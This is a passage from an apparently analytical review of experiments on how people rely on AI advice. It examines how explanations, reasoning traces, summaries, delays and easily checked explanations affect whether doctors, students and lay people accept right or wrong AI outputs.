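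Accuracy also does not capture the most common way a wrong prediction could mislead these doctors. If a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her score stayed at zero, so she would count as unaffected even though she had followed the AI.

The doctors also left many of the AI's right predictions unused. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, but if they had always copied the AI, it would have been right about 79% of the time. Counting any of their three diagnoses, the doctors were right about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first. That may be sensible in a clinic, where a doctor can keep several possibilities open and order a test.

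Because the two tasks were not comparable, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This shows that the students were generally more inclined to accept its predictions, but not necessarily that they were worse at judging them.

The formal comparison has a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students. But anyone who failed to solve the cases the AI got wrong counts as deferential, even if they ignored the AI.

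This matters little for lay people, because someone with a 70% chance of diagnosing each of two moles correctly would get both wrong only 9% of the time. But a doctor with an 11.5% chance on each of two or three cases would get them all wrong about three times in four. The doctors' lower rate of deference may therefore mean only that they could diagnose a few more of these cases than the students could.

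The same definition makes another finding hard to interpret. Lay people classed as deferential were 65.8% accurate without AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest, and MIT's article reports that the people who deferred most performed worst without AI. That may well be true, but weak performers are also more likely to miss both moles for reasons unrelated to the AI.

In the detailed results, resilience did not rise steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI's article says that it scaled directly with experience. Compared with participants who had one to three years' experience, those with 10 to 20 years were less often deferential by 16.4 points, but those with more than 20 years were hardly different. Self-reported knowledge of skin disease was a clearer predictor. Participants who reported more knowledge were less often deferential by 7.3 points.

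This does not show that the doctors were easily misled. The experiments on mammograms and X-rays suggest that knowing the subject helps, but this experiment adds less to that evidence than the headlines imply.

The ranking of displays among doctors is uncertain too. According to MIT's article, clinicians did best with the prediction alone. It raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 21.6 for heat maps, 21.0 for similar photographs and 17.7 for texts. The 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and the texts was not statistically significant. When a correct answer among any of their three diagnoses counted, heat maps came first, with a gain of 48.8 points against 45.0 for the prediction alone, and texts again came last.

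Texts may have given the doctors a different benefit by making their confidence a better guide to whether their diagnosis was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.084 without AI and 0.494 with texts. The same kind of text had the opposite effect on lay people when it appeared beside wrong predictions, though both findings are tentative.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

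People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's might be harder to mislead. The experiment by Xu and colleagues could test this, unlike those on eardrums and X-rays, because it randomised whether participants saw the AI's output before or after answering on their own. Those who saw it first gave a diagnosis with the output in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared.

Showing the AI's prediction first made no measurable difference to final accuracy. The gap was 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among doctors, both well within the range of chance. The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI came first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among doctors who read texts, but neither difference was significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. The group had only about 19 doctors, so 19 points is about four people.

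Columbia DBMI's article treats whether users diagnosed before or after seeing the AI's output as almost as important as who the users were. The results suggest this but don't establish it. The two groups also gave their final answers under different conditions, since those who diagnosed first could still see the AI's output and the others had to remember it.

Asking doctors for a diagnosis first may also have a drawback. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if given before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little if given afterwards. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians diagnose first, to preserve their independent judgement.

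### Lay people on other tasks

The pattern among lay people also appears outside skin diagnosis. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

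Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both people working alone and people working with the AI. Explanations could have produced that improvement just by making people agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI roughly as accurate as people.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how much people know about the task. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Wang and Yin compared a task people felt they knew something about, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, with an unfamiliar one, predicting what kind of trees covered a piece of land.

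Wang and Yin tried four kinds of explanation, including similar cases and a breakdown of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They tested whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and match their trust to its reliability. On the forest task, many of the explanations did not help with any of the three. On the reoffending task, the feature breakdown helped the most.

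This is roughly what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' theorems. But the tasks differed in more than familiarity, and people can feel knowledgeable about crime without being able to predict it.

People may also fail to benefit from an explanation because they barely read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether university students in Portugal would finish their degrees. Participants saw a student's grades, background and finances, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Three groups also saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. A fourth saw no explanation.

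In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before making their final choice. Spillner and colleagues had also hidden an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. Participants also had little reason to keep reading, because the instruction came with the easiest student in the set and the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who saw it.

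People did spend more time on explanations when the AI gave them a reason to by disagreeing with them. When it agreed, they took a little over half as long. They took about four times as long with text explanations as with none, about three times as long with bar charts, and just under twice as long with highlights.

Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people took longer on harder cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so participants ended up almost as accurate as they would have been if they had copied it every time.

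A brief glance can therefore raise a novice's score, because the improvement comes from the prediction, but finding a flaw in the AI's reasons takes more than a glance.

### Specialists who did better with explanations

Spitzer and colleagues found a clear benefit from one format of AI output. They gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format. The standard output gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second format listed five ranked diagnoses with reasons, and the third explained a single diagnosis step by step.

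The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with standard output. Standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 points over no AI and the ranked list raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The researchers attribute the advantage to better checking, since doctors who can follow each step can see where a mistake occurs. Their data only partly support this. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, with ranges that cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

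| Format | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (first one) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations followed wrong AI diagnoses about as often as those who saw the standard output. They did better mainly because they followed more of the correct diagnoses. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), which would be surprising if they had checked the steps carefully.

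GPT-4 was also right more often when it explained step by step (80% of cases) than with the standard output (75%), so the step-by-step group had better advice. In cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the standard group 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. Another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the step-by-step format. The format therefore probably has some real advantage, but the experiment does not establish how large it is.

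The clearest result is that radiologists who saw the ranked list followed GPT-4's wrong first choice in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities can look like a complete set, so a doctor stops thinking of others. Showing more alternatives therefore does not necessarily lead to more critical thinking.

The step-by-step texts may not show how GPT-4 reached its answer. The published example gives the diagnosis before the findings that support it, so it is more like an after-the-fact rationale than a reasoning trace. All the participants were specialists, so the result may not carry over to patients.

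Dermatologists also improved when they saw explanations based on the signs they look for. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained a classifier partly on images in which dermatologists had marked recognised signs of melanoma. Its explanation named one sign, such as radial lines at part of the edge, and outlined it so that a dermatologist could check it.

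Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of moles with only an AI's prediction to help them, then diagnosed the same images at least two weeks later with an explanation added. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Less experienced dermatologists gained as much as experienced ones.

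The explanations always came second, so part of the gain could come from practice or greater care the second time. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember such images poorly, which makes memory of particular moles an unlikely cause but does not rule out practice or greater care.

The overall figures do not separate right predictions from wrong ones, but the split can be estimated for the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracker. They made 400 diagnoses in each round. Agreement with the AI rose from 342 diagnoses to 355, and correct diagnoses rose from about 336 to 345. Since there were only two possible answers, they accepted about 11 more right predictions and two more wrong ones. The improvement in this smaller group was not significant on its own. It appears to have come from following good advice more often, and there is no sign that explanations helped these dermatologists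 catch more errors.

Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it gave an explanation. With only the prediction, their eyes stopped on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With an explanation added, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. Accuracy also rose, but not statistically significantly. The earlier system showed every sign the classifier detected, including doubtful ones, while the later system showed only the sign detected with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues think this may be one reason for the later system's better result.

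### What meta-analyses hide

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) pooled the results of many experiments, so its findings depend less on any one small sample or unusual task. People performed better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but adding explanations to the predictions had no detectable effect on performance. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the predictions.

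*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments to compare people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to this result.

By that standard, the lay people's results in the skin experiment would count as a loss even though the AI helped them, because the AI scored 83.3% on its own. The primary care doctors' results would also count as a loss, even though their accuracy almost tripled.

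Averages also mix different kinds of people. In the raw figures, text explanations helped lay people the most and primary care doctors the least, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either group. Most experiments on reliance use novices, so readers can learn little about specialists from a pooled result unless the analysts separate them.

Above all, a pooled effect on accuracy can be zero even when explanations have changed people's behaviour. If the AI in the skin experiment had been right 57.5% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, lay people would have scored equally well with the text and with the prediction alone. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show no effect, even though the text would have led people to accept about five more of every 100 right predictions and six or seven more of every 100 wrong ones.

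## Experiments that show users the model's reasoning

People who see a language model's reasoning beside its answer tend to trust the answer more. Some experiments suggest they also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

In the skin experiment, GPT-4V had to defend a label that another model had chosen. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it may reveal things that a defence would leave out, such as a mistake, hesitation between two answers, or failure to consider a fact that the reader knows is important. These are reasons to show users the trace. However, a reader who cannot check the steps sees only a fluent, orderly text that ends in the answer, and may take this as a sign that the answer is right. The trace may also omit what actually influenced the answer, as the hint tests showed.

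### Hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow the subject but could not easily check the answer. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems, in mathematics, physics and chemistry, came from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

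Five groups of about 25 people each saw a different display. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full trace that DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read a one-sided rationale in which another model explained afterwards why the answer was correct. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer, which a model also wrote afterwards.

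The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column gives *d′*, the measure of discrimination.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 |
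| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read the full trace could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read arguments for and against, but they accepted more answers overall (64.5% compared with 57.3%). Compared with seeing the answer alone, reading the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The figures for the full trace therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

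The conclusion fits the one-sided rationale slightly better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, although acceptance of right answers rose by 13.6 points.

The paper also reports "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It says that traces and rationales increased false trust, but the rate was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with the one-sided rationale, 41.9% with the full trace and 40.9% with arguments for and against. In a footnote, the paper attributes the high rate for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge.

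Many of these differences may be due to chance, since each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. If neither the full trace nor the two-sided arguments had any real effect on discrimination, and every judgement were independent, a difference from the answer alone as large as the one in the table, in either direction, would still appear about one time in seven or eight. Each person made eight judgements, so the judgements are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

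The two-sided arguments are the most promising display for reducing acceptance of wrong answers, but the case against an answer can have little substance. In the paper's example, DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly. The arguments against its solution list mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identify none in the solution itself.

### How a helpful trace affects judgement

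After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales, even though a different model wrote them after the AI had answered. They said yes for only 56.5% of the full traces, which DeepSeek R1 produced while working out its answers.

Finding a trace helpful was a weak sign that the answer was right. The paper's figures imply that answers were right about 55% of the time when participants found the trace helpful and 44% of the time when they did not. But participants accepted 86.7% of the answers in the first case and 35.6% in the second.

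Acting on a weak sign makes sense when half the answers are wrong, but less sense when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the sign were equally informative, an answer would have about an 83% chance of being right after a helpful trace and 76% after an unhelpful one. These figures are close to the invented ones in the Bayes' rule example, where the novice should accept the answer either way.

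### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements at each level.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
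| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided rationale | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer could compare it with the AI's, and adding text to the AI's answer did not make their judgements more accurate. Few participants were this confident, so the low figures for the full trace and the two-sided arguments are only weak evidence that extra text confused them. The 61.5%, for instance, is probably eight correct judgements out of 13.

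In Palod and colleagues' experiment, two-sided arguments helped most among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among those who could not, the full reasoning trace produced both the most correct judgements and the lowest rate of false trust. Palod and colleagues say that two-sided arguments help most when people are not confident that they can solve the problem, but this is true only of the first group.

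This result is better than the theory predicts for someone who knows nothing about the task. But the participants had studied science at school and may have recognised some mistakes in problems they could not solve. A trace that repeatedly changes direction may also look unreliable to someone who cannot follow the mathematics. The experiment tested neither explanation.

### When the reader knows something the model does not

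Visible reasoning should be especially useful to people who know a relevant fact that the model lacks, because they can see that the model has not considered it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people playing hiring managers.

Participants predicted whether each of 40 job candidates would be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating for "personality fit", which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Participants made a prediction alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final prediction, earning 7.5 cents for each correct one.

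One group saw only the recommendation. The other two also saw edited versions of the reasoning from the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The brief version gave one line of reasoning, and the extensive version gave three that all reached the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
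| Agreement when only the person knew the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once the person knew the rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups followed the AI less once they knew more than it did, but the drop was smaller among those who saw reasoning. With the extra rating, both versions of the reasoning raised agreement by about four points (*p* < 0.001), even though participants had already committed to an answer and knew what the AI was missing.

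Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The smaller gain in accuracy supports this but probably overstates the harm. The gain is accuracy in the second half of the experiment minus accuracy in the first. It was smaller partly because the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was usually a good idea.

The task was also artificial. The researchers generated the hiring outcomes from a formula, and participants did not learn during the task whether a prediction was correct. A real manager might be more confident in an impression from an interview, or might learn over time that the AI misjudges certain candidates.

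*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar risk among raters who used different forms of AI assistance. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement had about half the odds of labelling an item correctly compared with unassisted raters. Raters who saw only its judgement also did worse than unassisted raters, but not by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that reasoning can make a wrong judgement more persuasive, although a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other do not prove that the two groups differ.

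### Which flaws readers notice

A flaw in the reasoning can warn readers only if they notice it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of an everyday situation, and a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound. In the rest, they removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

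| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and can check an invented detail against the picture, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. This is harder for novices, and the problem is probably worse in medicine than in everyday morality, where most adults have some relevant experience.

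Missing steps also seem to be common. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check reasoning written by six models, with no planted errors, for the same flaws. It found missing steps in about 56% to 68% of the texts, depending on which model wrote them. Some of those steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

Participants who noticed a planted flaw rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it averaged 3.12, almost as high as the rating for sound reasoning. This could mean that people lose trust when they find an error, or that people who already distrust the verdict look harder for one. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were closely related. Every participant also had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, so they may have read more carefully than someone using a chatbot at home.

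The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" in some texts and "definitely" in others. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their trust ratings hardly differed between tones. Park and colleagues think the confident language made participants scrutinize the texts less.

However, these percentages appear to include the sound texts. They average about 46%, while the detection rates for the three planted flaws average about 58%. So a confident tone may have made people less willing to report an error in any text, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

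*Seeing the Reasoning* reports an experiment in which 68 people checked factual claims with advice from an AI. They trusted the AI more and were more likely to follow its advice when it expressed certainty, and less so when it expressed uncertainty. Correct reasoning also increased trust and use of the advice. As with confidence scores, hedging helps users only if the AI hedges more on wrong answers than on right ones.

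### Readers who can check the steps

Grade-school arithmetic is a favourable case for visible reasoning, because most adults can check each calculation. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 American undergraduates ten worked solutions each. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Three interactive formats, which coloured the quantities and let students move through the steps, raised this to 80.6% to 85.6%.

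Students also found the faulty step more often with a diagram of the steps (85.2%) than with plain text (66.1%). This suggests that some of them knew enough to find the errors but needed help following the text. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well they could tell right solutions from wrong ones, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group.

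Adding structure to a model's reasoning does not always help users find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six formats for reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct texts. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% of the planted errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct texts. The samples are small, but they give no reason to assume that the format people like best helps them most.

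Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a format designed to make reasoning easier to check. The format divided a solution into self-contained steps, each with its goal and assumptions, and let users click to see which earlier steps it depended on. Eighty people judged four solutions to grade-school problems, two right and two wrong. Those who saw the new format rated it more useful and easier to use than plain reasoning, but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for plain reasoning. The difference was not statistically significant.

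The new format may even have made mistakes harder to notice. Only 13 of the 37 people who used it recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 who read plain reasoning. Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the format's benefits, since the new solutions were about three times as long.

In Schröppel's experiment, 19 of 43 adults failed to recognise either wrong solution to a grade-school problem, even with plain reasoning. Participants did much better in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lim and colleagues planted the errors, while Schröppel used the model's own mistakes. The model solved about 95% of problems of this kind, so the ones it got wrong may have confused people too. Planted errors may therefore make visible reasoning look more useful than it is.

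Puduppully and colleagues found that a right answer can follow invalid reasoning, so a wrong step does not prove that the answer is wrong. But finding one gives a capable reader good reason to work through the problem again.

Reasoning can also help people understand what a system has done. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025), in *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, studied 84 people who analysed data with an AI assistant. Seeing the assistant's reasoning significantly improved how faithfully they understood what the data represented, which may in turn have improved their task performance. The reasoning presumably shows how the assistant interpreted a request, so users can compare that with what they meant even if they could not do the analysis themselves.

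### Full traces and summaries

The major commercial models usually show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared the two in an experiment with 559 people. Participants answered ten logic questions like those used for American law-school admission, and had to consult an AI chatbot about each one. The chatbot answered five of the ten correctly.

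| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries and full traces both raised trust, but neither raised scores. People who saw full traces scored lowest, with an average closest to the five correct answers they would have got by copying the AI. In written comments, 35.3% of them described the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries. Others found the traces too much to read, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

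The lower scores may have had other causes. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, but its full traces are not available, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but participants could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-5 may have handled better. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer.

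The comparison between participants who saw summaries and those who saw only answers is easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale but did not improve scores. They also did not help people recognise their own mistakes. With or without a summary, participants were only about six points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

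Visible reasoning can affect trust even when there is no answer to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot that showed either no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that emphasised expertise. The version they saw affected how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed.

The other comparisons do not show that either full traces or summaries are better for judging answers. Palod and colleagues found a higher *d′* with the full trace than with the summary, but the difference could easily be chance. Chen, Gao and Liang found that brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects on agreement, but both were edited texts, so they did not test a raw trace. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw DeepSeek R1 traces as the hardest to interpret and summaries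 as somewhat easier.

The summary is easier to read, but it may leave out hesitations and false starts that could warn a reader, because Palod and colleagues asked the summarising model for a "very concise and clear" account of the trace. Among people who thought they might solve a problem, 51.8% of judgements were correct with the summary and 61.7% with the full trace. This difference is consistent with a loss of useful warnings, but it comes from a small subgroup.

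Visible reasoning, whether a full trace or a summary, is therefore most likely to help someone who can check a step and has a reason to do so. For people who cannot check the steps, the experiments show increased trust more consistently than improved judgement. The full-trace results from Palod and colleagues may be an exception, but a larger experiment would have to confirm them.

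## Experiments with other remedies

A good remedy for over-trust would lead people to accept fewer wrong outputs without also accepting fewer right ones, and would work for people who know little about the subject. Of the remedies tested, links to outside sources come closest to meeting both conditions. Confidence signals help people judge which answers are doubtful, but have not improved their decisions. Enforced pauses and easily checked explanations have reduced over-reliance, but mostly on tasks where an ordinary person could spot the mistake.

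### Making people think first

People may miss an AI's errors because they never stop to look for them. Medicine has long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. They are used at the moment of decision, unlike the tutorial in He and colleagues' logic experiment, which taught people that the AI could be wrong. That tutorial made no measurable difference overall.

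In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals.

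In the ordinary designs, this advice appeared at once, in one case with a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. The forcing designs delayed it in different ways:

- Participants had to click a button to see the advice.
- Participants had to answer first, and could then revise their answer.
- Participants had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to replace. The last row is an estimate based on the other figures.

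| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about five. This suggests that people became more selective, not just more sceptical. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

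The two effects almost cancelled out in the total score because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. On these rough figures, forcing people to think would reduce the number of correct decisions if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. Forcing them to think could still be worthwhile when following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants rated these designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is that people who gave higher ratings for trust and liking did worse when the AI was wrong. But this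 may also be because trusting people are more inclined to follow a machine, whatever the design.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that the forcing designs mainly helped high scorers, which is true of the complete decision, including the choice of the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of complete decisions that high scorers got right from 2% to 11%. Low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups became much better at picking the ingredient to replace, with gains of 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers.

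Unlike the man with the mole, these participants already had knowledge they could use to check the AI, and a pause gave them time to use it. The AI's errors all came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. If a plate held rice and the AI's list did not include it, anyone who compared the two could see the problem. Without AI, people picked the right ingredient from a list of roughly ten in about half of these meals.

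The same kind of delay may achieve little on a harder subject. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's output did not measurably change accuracy.

### Making errors easy to see

People who have time to check an AI's answer may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of such a choice, which people may make without much conscious thought. A person can rely on the AI with almost no effort, or can check its answer or solve the task alone. On this account, people check or solve the task themselves when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort.

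Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and checking would raise someone's accuracy to 95%. If a right answer earns one cent, checking earns an average of 0.15 cents more per question, and hardly anyone would bother. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking earns an average of 7.5 cents more. An explanation can also make checking worthwhile, but only if it makes checking much easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it chose, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

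In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce over-reliance compared with the prediction alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected this for the small mazes, which people can solve quickly without help, but not for the medium ones. The path did reduce over-reliance in the large mazes, where solving is slow but following a line is still fairly quick. It also raised overall accuracy, so any right answers people rejected did not cancel the benefit.

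The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. The second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which contain the same information but are tedious to trace. People who read the directions over-relied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In the third study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people do not follow an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

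The fourth study varied the benefit instead of the effort. The 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied on the AI less when correct answers paid more, whether or not they saw the highlighted path.

The last study measured how much participants valued explanations. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's prediction and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

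These results support the cost-benefit account, but the mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every participant already knew the rules of a maze, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made every wrong explanation contain a visible error. They point out that real explanations are seldom so good.

The account helps explain why similar displays fail elsewhere. The man with the mole has a lot to gain from a right answer, but the AI's rationale does not make the answer any easier for him to check, and his easiest reliable check is still to see a doctor.

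Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing designs fit the same account, because a delay or an extra click makes relying on the AI take more effort. If so, these designs make checking relatively more attractive but do not improve anyone's ability to check.

### Showing how confident the model is

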